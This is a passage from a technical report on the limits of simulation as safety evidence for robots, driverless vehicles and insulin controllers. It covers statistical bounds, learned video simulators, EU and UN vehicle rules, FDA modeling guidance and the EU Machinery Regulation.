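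*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines physical runs with simulations to compute a confidence interval for the physical machine's failure probability. For each possible value of that probability, the method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the value before every physical run. If the value is correct, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold, so the method rules out the value if that happens. The remaining values form the interval. Simulators determine the size of the bets, and those that better predict the physical results get more weight. Only physical results determine whether a bet wins or loses, so the interval is valid however inaccurate the simulators are. On average, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of the other methods tested, and 32% narrower with at most 30 physical runs.

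A good simulator makes the money from the bets grow faster, but only up to a limit. When betting against a failure probability μ, one clean physical run can multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − μ). Ruling out μ = 0.001 therefore takes at least 2,995 clean physical runs, the same number the zero-failure formula requires. Even a perfect simulator cannot reduce the number of physical runs this method needs to establish a very low failure bound.

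### Learned video simulators

Physics-based simulators need a model of every object and surface. A newer kind of simulator, called a world model, is a neural network trained on video. Given the current camera images and the robot's next movements, it generates the images that should follow. The controller responds to the generated images, and the cycle repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports the largest comparison with real robots among the recent papers. The team fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video model as the simulator and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot. On five familiar tasks, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt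 performance most. Unfamiliar objects were the most harmful and added clutter the least.

The team also used the simulator to search for dangerous behaviour. After the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both behaviours recurred when the team recreated the scenes with physical props. This is a promising way to find failures without endangering anyone, but these examples don't show how often the search misses a failure.

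Other world models overestimate how well controllers perform. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that simulated success rates on four tasks correlate strongly with physical ones but are slightly higher. Each comparison used 20 starting configurations per task, so the rates are imprecise. Ten successes in 20 trials, for example, are compatible with any true rate from 27% to 73%. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton, although the generated video showed a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data that consist mostly of successes.

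Showing a missed grasp as a successful lift is the worst kind of error for a safety test, because the failure isn't counted. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this an interaction hallucination and adds simulated failures to the training data. Further training in *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. On its best-fit line for the earlier models, a controller that never succeeds has a predicted success rate of about 9%. These tests compared predictions with results from a conventional simulator, so they don't measure the gap to physical robots. An error of seven points is also about 70 times the failure probability of 0.001 that the warehouse manufacturer wants to show.

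In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), additional training raised the share of failures detected from 53% to 70%, measured three-quarters of the way through a run, with false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The training data included these runs, so the result may not hold for new ones.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that even the one that tracked success rates best could be wrong about how and when controllers fail. In one example, the controller failed while placing an object, but the model predicted that the controller would fail while carrying it. In another, moving a basket made the controller fail almost every time, but the model still predicted a high success rate. An engineer who relied on that prediction would approve the controller for conditions in which it does not work.

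Video models have further drawbacks for the warehouse rule. They produce images, while the STL formula needs distances and speeds, so another program has to measure these in the video and adds its own errors. Automatic judges can also be badly wrong. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes cases where a language model gave high task-completion scores to videos in which almost nothing moved. The world model in *RoboWorld*, like Veo, made most of its errors when the robot touched objects. The Veo runs lasted eight seconds, and the Gemini Robotics Team describes consistent video of a minute or more, the length of one warehouse mission, as a future goal.

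### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to replace sampling with proof even for very capable AI systems. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

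The main objection is that no world model is accurate enough. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof establishes facts about a model, not about the world. He also argued that, for most serious threats from AI, nobody has complete enough models or precise enough measurements of the starting conditions to support strong guarantees.

For the warehouse robot, a proof that the simulated score always exceeds 0.15 m would reduce the simulated term in the inequality for paired runs from 0.001 to zero. The gap term would still be 0.05, so the bound for the physical robot would fall only from 0.051 to 0.05. Reducing the gap term requires physical evidence, which better proof software cannot supply.

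Supporters reply that a world model can be useful if it gives a range of outcomes rather than an exact prediction. The proof then holds as long as the real outcome falls within that range. A model that allows any braking above 1.2 m/s² is much easier to defend than one that predicts 2 m/s², and an inspector can test it by braking the robot on a wet floor. However, the robot has to move more slowly, because the controller must be safe with the weakest braking the model allows.

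Another response is to check the model during operation. If the robot's movements depart from the predicted range, a simple backup controller takes over and stops it. This suits a warehouse robot, which is rarely dangerous when it stands still, much better than an aircraft. Even in a warehouse, the backup can take over too late. If weak brakes are detected only when the robot starts to brake for a worker, the backup controller can do no better than keep braking.

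Supporters also argue that every safety claim relies on some model of the world, and that outsiders can at least inspect the assumptions of an explicit model. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

The strength of the objection depends on what the world model has to describe. Engineers can find a range of brake behavior that is safe to assume and narrow enough to be useful. But a range that includes everything workers might do makes the distance rule impossible to satisfy, and if the range is narrower, someone has to show how often real workers act outside it.

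## What road-vehicle law requires of simulation

Since 2022 the European Union has accepted simulation as part of the evidence for approving driverless vehicles, provided the manufacturer shows that the simulator is fit for purpose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. It governs type approval, in which an authority approves a design once and the approval covers every vehicle built to it.

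A manufacturer cannot get the approval through simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as one in which a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and the manufacturer may not replace these with simulated ones. But the Regulation does not specify how many times to repeat each test. Even if the scenario were drawn at random, a single success would show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is at most 95%. Any statistical evidence about rare failures therefore has to come from the manufacturer's own simulations and test driving.

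The Commission amended the Regulation in March 2026 but left the rules on simulators unchanged. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly concerns self-parking cars. It adds the technical requirements that the Commission thought necessary before lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

### The simulation handbook

The manufacturer must give the authority what the Regulation calls a "simulation handbook", along with the matching release of the simulator and the data it produced. The handbook contains the credibility assessment, a documented evaluation of whether the simulator is fit for a stated testing purpose. This process establishes the range of uses for which simulated results can count towards approval.

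The assessment starts with how badly people could be hurt if a model were wrong and how much its results influence the vehicle. The most critical models need a full credibility assessment, the least critical need none, and the assessor decides about those in between. Road law does not cover the warehouse robot, but if it did, its braking model would clearly need the full assessment, while a program that only plots results would not.

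The handbook starts with how the manufacturer manages the simulator. The manufacturer records what changed in each release, which software and hardware it used, and how its internal reviewers accepted the release. It must keep every version that produced certification data and be able to trace the data to the right version. Without such records, engineers could correct the tyre model, compare the new version with physical tests, and then submit runs from the old version.

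Next, the manufacturer documents how it identifies and trains the skills of the people who validate the simulator and the people who use it to test the vehicle. This process follows ISO 9001, a general quality-management standard, or something similar. If the manufacturer buys models or data from outside, it also explains why it trusts them.

The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to describe the measurements it used to validate each model, their quality, and how it adjusted the model to fit them. These measurements must cover the functions that the simulator imitates, so brake tests on a dry floor would not support simulated missions on a wet one. The manufacturer must be able to trace each simulated result to its setup. If a model has random elements, the manufacturer must know its variance and be able to replay its runs exactly, which in practice means storing the random seeds.

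The manufacturer also lists the simulator's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, and the scenarios used for validation. One clause requires enough validation scenarios for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in other scenarios. No finite set of physical tests can establish this unless the gap between simulation and reality changes smoothly between tested scenarios or stays below a known limit. The Regulation does not require the manufacturer to justify either assumption explicitly.

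### From verification to a safety margin

In the Regulation, verification means checking that the simulator correctly implements its equations. The manufacturer tests the code for errors, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and measures how strongly the results depend on each parameter.

The warehouse robot's braking distance is a simple test case. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² from 1.2 m/s, the exact distance is 0.36 m. A simulator that updates ten times a second, using the speed at the end of each step, gives 0.30 m. This 6 cm error is half the margin in a mission where the robot came within 0.62 m of a worker. With 100 updates a second, the simulated distance is 0.354 m, a negligible error.

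Sensitivity analysis shows which parameters engineers should measure most carefully. If the robot brakes 10% less strongly, it needs another 4 cm to stop, but if a 0.1-second delay between camera and brakes is 10% longer, it needs only 1.2 cm more. The engineers should therefore use more of their physical tests to measure floor grip than to measure the delay.

Validation compares the simulator with reality. The manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as how often the sensors detect an object, the vehicle's speed over time or when braking begins. It also chooses a measure of agreement and a threshold the simulator must reach. It may validate the vehicle, sensor and environment models separately, validate the integrated system, or do both. Separate checks could miss a fault that arises only when the parts work together, such as a delay in passing the camera's detections to the brakes.

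The Regulation repeatedly refers to the "correlation" between simulated and physical results. If this means statistical correlation, it is a poor criterion for safety. Suppose every simulated distance to a worker is 0.3 m too large. Simulated and real distances then have a perfect correlation of 1, but a robot that comes as close as 0.3 m to a worker appears to stay at least 0.6 m away. A limit on the size of optimistic errors would catch this. The Regulation allows manufacturers to use such a limit but does not require it.

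In the last step, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, for example by comparing two tyre models. It then calculates how much these uncertainties together could change the simulated outcome and adds a safety margin if necessary. It should also try to separate natural variation, such as differences in how workers walk, from uncertainty that more measurements could reduce, such as the grip of a particular floor.

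Suppose the robot's braking could be as weak as 1.5 m/s², which adds 0.12 m to the stopping distance, and distance measurements could be wrong by 0.10 m. Adding the two gives a margin of 0.22 m. Treating them as independent errors and combining their squares gives √(0.12² + 0.10²), or about 0.16 m. The simulated robot would have to stay at least 0.72 m from people under the first method and 0.66 m under the second. The Regulation calls for "proper safety margins" but doesn't specify a method, so a run with a closest distance of 0.70 m could fail under the first method or pass under the second.

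### Who sets the thresholds

The manufacturer supplies most of the numbers. It defines the acceptance criteria for the vehicle's overall risk, justifies the tolerance between simulation and reality, sets the threshold for agreement in its analysis of the simulator, and adds the safety margin. The credibility assessment is supposed to compare the quality achieved with the quality required, but the Regulation provides no scale for measuring either.

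The authority must assess the documentation and can refuse approval if the argument does not convince it. It may also carry out physical tests of the complete simulator but does not have to, so it could accept the simulator without making a paired run of its own. The mandatory track and road tests provide physical runs, but nobody is required to simulate the same scenarios and compare the results. The people who assess the safety concept need expertise in two vehicle safety standards and an understanding of cybersecurity, but the listed requirements do not mention simulation or statistics.

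A badly worded clause leaves it unclear whether the authority can overrule the manufacturer about the expertise of the manufacturer's team. It states that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this forbids the authority to adopt the manufacturer's opinion in place of its own. But lawyers more often write "substitute its judgment *for* that of the manufacturer", which would forbid the authority to overrule the manufacturer. This second meaning is probably the intended one, because the preceding sentence makes the manufacturer's own demonstration the basis for the decision. Other language versions of the Regulation are equally binding and might settle the question. If the authority does have to defer, it must find fault with the evidence to reject a simulator, even if it thinks the team is incompetent.

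The new rules for self-parking cars give the authority more power, because it sets the pass and fail criteria for the physical tests. The manufacturer still specifies the safety distance and the smallest person the system must detect. The general rules excuse a collision if another road user cuts in too closely, but self-parking cars must avoid "all collisions" with anyone who enters their path, and no number of collision-free runs can prove that they will.

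A shared scale for simulator quality would make it easier to compare handbooks from different manufacturers. ISO/PAS 34506:2026, on qualifying virtual test environments, defines three levels. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. Manufacturers can follow ISO/PAS 34506 voluntarily, but the EU Regulation predates it and does not refer to it.

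### A target without a confidence level

A footnote in the Regulation suggests an indicative criterion for the vehicle's overall risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that it leads to an equally acceptable level of risk. For comparison, the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at their assumed average of 25 miles per hour.

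The footnote gives no confidence level, and the amount of evidence needed depends heavily on it. A manufacturer needs about 7 million hours without a death to support the target at 50% confidence, 30 million at 95% and 46 million at 99%. A thousand simulators running in real time would take 3.4 years to complete 30 million hours. Faster-than-real-time simulation or importance sampling could shorten this considerably.

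The manufacturer also has to estimate how often simulated collisions or rule breaches would cause deaths. If one simulated collision in 100 would be fatal, the target allows one collision per 100,000 hours, and the manufacturer can support a claim to meet that limit at 95% confidence with 300,000 collision-free simulated hours. That claim depends on the one-in-100 fatality rate, which would have to come from accident data or an injury model.

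Monitoring after approval can check the claim, but only slowly. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving eight hours a day would take nearly seven years to complete 30 million hours. The Regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to report more frequent events. They must notify the authorities without delay of safety-critical occurrences, including collisions in which someone needs medical help. They must also report each year on other events, such as faults and driving outside the approved conditions.

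### The United Nations texts

In June 2026 WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, voted for two texts on automated driving. They have the same technical requirements but fall under different treaties and have different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185, which belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognize each other's approvals, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted and take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. François Guichard, the secretary of the working party that prepared the texts, also expects it to take effect in January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

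Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that does not involve mutual recognition. On 24 June, 12 parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and three others abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The regulation does not directly bind manufacturers. Each party is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, and to explain in writing if it cannot.

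Both texts require a safety case, monitoring after release, and an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria.

The safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval authority reviews the case under Regulation No. 185. Under the Global Technical Regulation, a designated assessor may do so, depending on the country.

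Mutual recognition makes the first review especially important. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the provision on the competence of authorities also applied to those that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority accepts a weak argument about a simulator, vehicles approved on that basis can enter other countries' markets.

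The assessor also carries out confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how to choose them, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes. The assessor may start from the system's description, its operating domain and the claims in the safety case, and may run the tests in simulation if the simulator is capable of them. Simulation is a low-effort way to check whether the manufacturer reported its results correctly. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator and its simulated tyres have too much grip, the confirmatory runs will contain the same error.

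### Why the UN preferred safety cases to fixed tests

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the two texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation did not prescribe a single performance metric.

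Vehicle makers and their suppliers favour this approach because it leaves room for innovation. A rule that prescribed a test for one kind of sensor, for example, could exclude a better sensor invented later. Their international associations, OICA and CLEPA, said after the June vote that safety cases ensure a high level of safety while allowing this flexibility. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor who leads research on safe autonomy, welcomed rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use. He expects common rules to prevent the fragmented national approaches that have caused confusion and extra work for developers.

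The European Commission had given a different reason in 2022, arguing that automated driving systems are so complex that performance requirements and tests need to be supplemented by documentation showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. This argument is especially strong for learned controllers, because a manufacturer can train a network on every manoeuvre in a published list of tests. A perfect score is then weak evidence of how the network will behave in situations not on the list.

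Fixed tests also have an advantage, because laboratories that run the same test can compare their results directly. Two assessors may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, so the flexible approach depends heavily on how well the assessor understands the evidence. In October 2026, Japan raised a related problem with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned in its paper that limited insight into the model's decisions makes behaviour hard to reproduce and the causes of accidents hard to find. It proposed first identifying the issues and then considering whether such systems need specific requirements.

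Monitoring can reveal mistakes in a safety case, particularly if it detects risk before accidents happen. A Commission paper from the same month examines measures of near misses and risky driving, using a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive 88.3% of the time. Such a measure resembles a robustness score and could also be calculated in simulation. A manufacturer could then compare the simulated and real distributions soon after release. A mismatch would be an early warning that the simulator or the mix of scenarios was wrong, but a match for ordinary driving would not prove that the simulator is right about rare crashes.

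### What the UN has not settled

A guidance document will explain how to apply both texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its May 2026 draft covers simulation credibility, confirmatory tests and the structure of safety cases, and adds no obligations. The working party revised it in September and sent it to WP.29's November session for discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that a vote could follow in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 will therefore probably take effect about two months before the guidance is final, and the first authorities to grant approvals may have to work from a draft.

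Officials are already collecting corrections for a second phase of work. A British paper from October, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. In the first case, a manufacturer could claim to meet a requirement that the assessor has no clear instructions for checking. The Commission has also listed open questions about testing and credibility, including how to test whether a safety case is suitable.

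Separately, regulators and industry are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle regulations. Britain and the Commission have proposed an approach based on Regulation No. 185, and OICA has proposed one of its own. GlobalAutoRegs lists outstanding issues including credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins, and the qualifications that authorities and testing bodies should have. The EU Regulation leaves largely the same matters for the manufacturer to justify.

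### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve designs before sale. In January 2026 the agency asked the public to comment on the draft Global Technical Regulation, in particular on whether it conflicts with American standards and how it would affect innovation (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

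The United States voted for the text in June, but the vote does not by itself require anyone to file a credibility assessment or a safety case. At the end of July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and it is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and "advanced testing methodologies", so the guidance could eventually address simulation.

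China also voted for the Global Technical Regulation and told the other parties it was willing to implement it. In January its representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system. More detail could make manufacturers' results easier to compare, but it could also reduce the flexibility that the industry values in the UN approach.

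### What the law asks of the statistics

The EU Regulation does not require a formal specification, although some of its rules are precise enough to become one. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold. The Regulation's values correspond to the formula

*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where *v* is the difference in speed, β is the automated vehicle's strongest braking, ρ is its reaction time and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, these are 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 30 km/h the threshold is 0.94 seconds, so the vehicle must avoid a collision if the other one cuts in more than about 7.9 m ahead. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

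Engineers could write this in STL as G(*cut-in above the threshold* implies G[0,10](*gap* > 0)), with a ten-second window of their own choosing. Other requirements, such as keeping "appropriate distances" from other road users, need the same kind of interpretation as the German traffic rules do.

The Regulation also does not require a stated failure probability or confidence level for the simulated results. The application form has a heading for the uncertainty of the results but prescribes no method for calculating it. The Regulation mentions confidence intervals only as one way to describe uncertain simulator parameters, and it sets no confidence level for them. A 95% interval for tyre grip, for example, is useful but does not bound how often the vehicle fails.

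The table lists the assumptions behind a simulation-based bound next to the clauses that come closest to them. "Part" means a part of Annex III, which covers how authorities assess compliance.

| Assumption | Closest clause in the EU Regulation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The formula expresses the rule | Part 1, point 1: numerical limits for some manoeuvres | How to interpret rules stated only in words |
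| The tested controller is the one on sale | Annex II, 8.2.1: software identification; Part 4, 3.2.6.2: results traceable to the simulation setup | Whether the setup record must include the controller's version |
| Chance picks each scenario independently | Part 4, 3.2.6.4: known variance and exact replay for random models | How to draw scenarios |
| Nobody repeats a batch until it passes | Part 2, 5.2: documented testing and failure tracking | How earlier attempts affect the bound |
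| The batch is large enough | None | The number of runs and the confidence level |
| Simulated scenarios occur as often as in real operation | Part 1, Appendix 1, point 5: evidence for assumptions about scenarios; Part 4, 3.2.6.3: data reflect the operating domain | How to estimate frequencies and allow for errors in them |
| The simulator gap is small or known | Part 4, 3.3.3.3, 3.4.5.5 and 3.4.5.9: justified tolerance, agreement threshold and safety margin | The largest acceptable gap and how often a run may exceed it |
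| The bound is low enough | Annex II, 7.1.1: acceptance criteria, with 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indication | The confidence level and the link between breaches and deaths |
| Conditions stay the same after approval | Part 5, 2.3: yearly report on performance in use | How large a change counts as significant |

The UN texts give the manufacturer similar freedom because they do not prescribe fixed test procedures or a single performance metric. A manufacturer could include an STL formula and a Clopper–Pearson bound in its safety case, and an assessor could ask for both, but the manufacturer could also choose a different kind of argument. Britain's draft safety principles do not contain a numerical target either.

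The Regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate in yearly reports that there are "no inconsistencies" with the safety performance assessed before release, but it sets no statistical criterion for an inconsistency. Suppose a manufacturer predicted one critical occurrence per million hours, and its 1,500 vehicles drive 4.4 million hours in the first year. It should expect about 4.4 critical occurrences. If there are nine, the prediction could still be correct, because chance alone would produce nine or more about 3.5% of the time. An authority that uses a 5% threshold would call this an inconsistency, while one that uses 1% would not.

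## Simulation evidence for medical devices, industrial robots and aircraft

European road-vehicle law lets simulation supplement the mandatory physical tests but not replace them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further in 2008 by accepting a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes in place of the animal trials normally required before automated insulin delivery was tested on patients.

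People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system measures glucose under the skin every few minutes, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. Too little insulin over many years damages the body, and a large overdose can kill within hours. Like the warehouse robot's controller, the dosing software acts on imperfect sensor readings, and a mistake can hurt someone before anyone notices.

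### The diabetes simulator

The model is called the UVA/Padova simulator, after the universities of Virginia and Padova. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes how it links equations for the stomach, the gut and glucose in the body with equations for insulin, and adds the errors of glucose sensors and pumps. Its 300 virtual patients are 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each represented by a list of parameters such as body weight and insulin sensitivity. According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, the parameters follow a joint distribution, which keeps their combinations realistic. Drawing each parameter separately could produce a small child who needs an adult's daily dose of insulin.

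The equations came from experiments in which about 200 people without diabetes ate meals containing labelled glucose, so researchers could track how quickly it entered and left the blood. The developers adapted the model to type 1 diabetes and compared it with clinical data on how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different patients. They also checked whether simulated glucose curves resembled those of real children and adults.

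The FDA accepted the simulator only for preclinical testing. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists the accepted uses as testing artificial pancreas systems, insulin analogues (modified forms of insulin) and glucose sensors. Simulation is also far quicker than an animal trial. *Diabetes Technology* reports that a day of automated control for one patient takes under two seconds to simulate, so one computer can simulate a day for all 300 patients in under ten minutes.

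Three hundred patients give only a loose statistical bound. If they were independent draws from the real population and a controller kept all of them safe, we could say with 95% confidence that it would fail in at most 1% of patients. For children alone, the bound is 3%. These bounds hold only if the engineers did not tune the controller on the same patients, and every developer has had the same patients. Researchers who train learned insulin controllers often use simglucose, an open-source version with only 30 patients, and testing a controller on the same 30 patients it trained on gives no valid bound.

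According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator also ignored daily changes in insulin sensitivity, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner. Suppose a controller gives one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate all day, but a patient needs only one per 12 g in the evening. For a 60 g dinner, the controller gives six units instead of five. If a unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra one could take it from 105 to 65, below the usual lower limit of 70. Running the early versions more times would not have revealed this fault. The 2017 version added daily rhythms, and its glucose curves closely matched recordings from real patients.

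### What the clinical trials still had to show

*Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients. It recommends the simulator for testing extreme situations and stability, and for ruling out poor designs. The FDA could accept an imperfect model because the next step was a small trial in which doctors watched the volunteers and could intervene.

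In 2019 Brown and colleagues reported a larger trial of a commercial system with a control algorithm from the University of Virginia. For six months, 112 people used the automated system and 56 used a pump and sensor without it. The share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other. Simulating the automated group's roughly 20,000 patient-days would take under 12 hours on one computer, but it would not show whether people keep wearing the device or enter their meals correctly.

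Nobody in the trial had severe low blood sugar, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% on its six-month probability for similar users of the automated system. One person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin, after the pump's insulin tubing failed. A simulator that models small dosing errors will not predict this unless it also models tubing failure.

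### Insulin and temporal logic

Researchers have also applied the procedure that the warehouse manufacturer would use to insulin controllers. In 2012 Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos combined models of a patient, an insulin pump and the patient's use of it, including device faults and common mistakes. They used robustness scores to search for the worst cases, and statistical model checking to estimate the probabilities of high and low glucose. In 2017 they and several colleagues tested an overnight controller that was already in clinical trials, running its actual software against a model of glucose and insulin. They found violations of the specified properties and used them to propose changes to the software.

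A simple overnight rule, with glucose *g* in mg/dL and time in minutes, could be

G[0,480](*g* > 70) and G[0,480] F[0,180](*g* < 180).

Glucose must never fall to 70 or stay at 180 or above for three hours. Both margins have the same unit, but the score can still rank nights badly. A night with a low of 50 scores −20, while a night on which glucose stays at 210 or above for three hours scores −30, even though the low is more dangerous for someone asleep. The developers would need separate limits for lows and highs, just as the warehouse manufacturer needs them for distance and speed.

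### How much evidence a model needs

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) gives a general method for judging models based on physics or other known mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. A simulator that generates video with a neural network would therefore need a different justification.

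The guidance builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. *Computational modeling and simulation* (Mezher, 2022) counted nine steps in the draft guidance. The applicant states the question the model will help answer and exactly how the model will be used. The applicant then rates the model's risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A riskier model needs stronger evidence that the code is correct, that the model agrees with experiments and that those experiments resemble the intended use. The European rules for driverless vehicles use a similar scale.

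The simulator for the early insulin controllers strongly influenced the decision whether to start a supervised trial, because it replaced the animal tests. Supervision limited the harm that a wrong decision could cause. The same simulator would have needed much stronger supporting evidence if it had been used to decide whether to sell the device to the public without a trial.

The harm the warehouse robot could cause depends largely on its weight and speed. At 1.2 m/s, a robot that weighs 500 kg with its load has 360 joules of kinetic energy, while a 20 kg robot has about 14 joules. V&V 40 doesn't prescribe a number of experiments, but the calculations for paired runs can be used to estimate how many might be proportionate for the heavy robot.

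| Use of the simulator | Influence | Harm if the decision is wrong | Possible physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which scenarios to stage physically | Low | Low, because other tests follow | A few brake and sensor tests |
| Allow a trial with trained staff and a supervisor at the stop button | High | Moderate | 59 paired runs, to bound large gaps at 5% |
| Support a failure probability near 0.001 in normal use, alongside physical missions | Medium | High | About 3,000 paired runs, or a justified hard limit on the gap |
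| Support one in a million with no other evidence | High | High | About 3 million paired runs, or assumptions that few assessors should accept |

A manufacturer could try to make the model look less influential by adding weak physical evidence. Even if ten demonstration drives on randomly chosen scenarios all succeed, the upper bound on the failure probability is still 26%. If the manufacturer claims a failure probability of one in a thousand, nearly all the support still comes from the simulator, and the assessor should rate the model's influence as high.

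### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union regulates the warehouse robot as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the product and signs the declaration of conformity itself. If a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" performs a safety function, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent assessor authorized by a member state. The Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirmed this requirement.

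The notified body can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's full quality system or examine each machine individually. If the learned system is built into a machine, only that system needs a notified body's assessment, so the manufacturer can still do its own assessment of the wheels and the battery.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The warehouse robot's network learned during development and stays fixed in use. Intertek (2025), a testing company, observes that most machine-learning systems work this way and suggests that the term may refer to a system's capabilities rather than to when it learns. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) interprets the rule as covering any machine learning used for safety functions. The literal wording favours a narrower reading, since a fixed network doesn't evolve. But the reason for outside assessment is uncertainty about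 how to judge the risk of a new technology, and that applies equally to a fixed network.

An official guide may settle the question, although it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters of the official guide appeared in October 2026, but the editorial group had not yet fully approved its draft on AI safety functions.

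The manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty through the robot's design. Suppose a conventional laser scanner stops the robot whenever someone comes too close, whatever the network commands. The scanner then performs the safety function, and the network only plans routes. For a device that detects people, the manufacturer can still declare conformity itself if it fully applies harmonized standards (standards the EU recognizes as meeting the legal requirements) that cover everything relevant. It must show that the scanner works and that the network cannot override it, which is much easier than bounding the network's failure probability.

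If the network does perform the safety function, several technical requirements apply to self-evolving systems:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
- The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

An STL formula could express the movement limit. The Regulation also requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations, a rule that allows no failure probability. Its more flexible general principles require the manufacturer to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and allow for the possibility that the state of the art may not let a machine fully meet every objective. A statistical bound fits into that risk assessment.

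A manufacturer can submit simulated runs, because the technical file must contain the results of calculations and tests. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe the testing and validation processes where appropriate. But the requirements set no criteria for a simulator's accuracy, and there is no equivalent of the road-vehicle credibility assessment, so the notified body has to decide what it will accept. The Regulation also requires physical load tests on every lifting machine before use, so a robot with a fork must pass them however accurate its simulator is.

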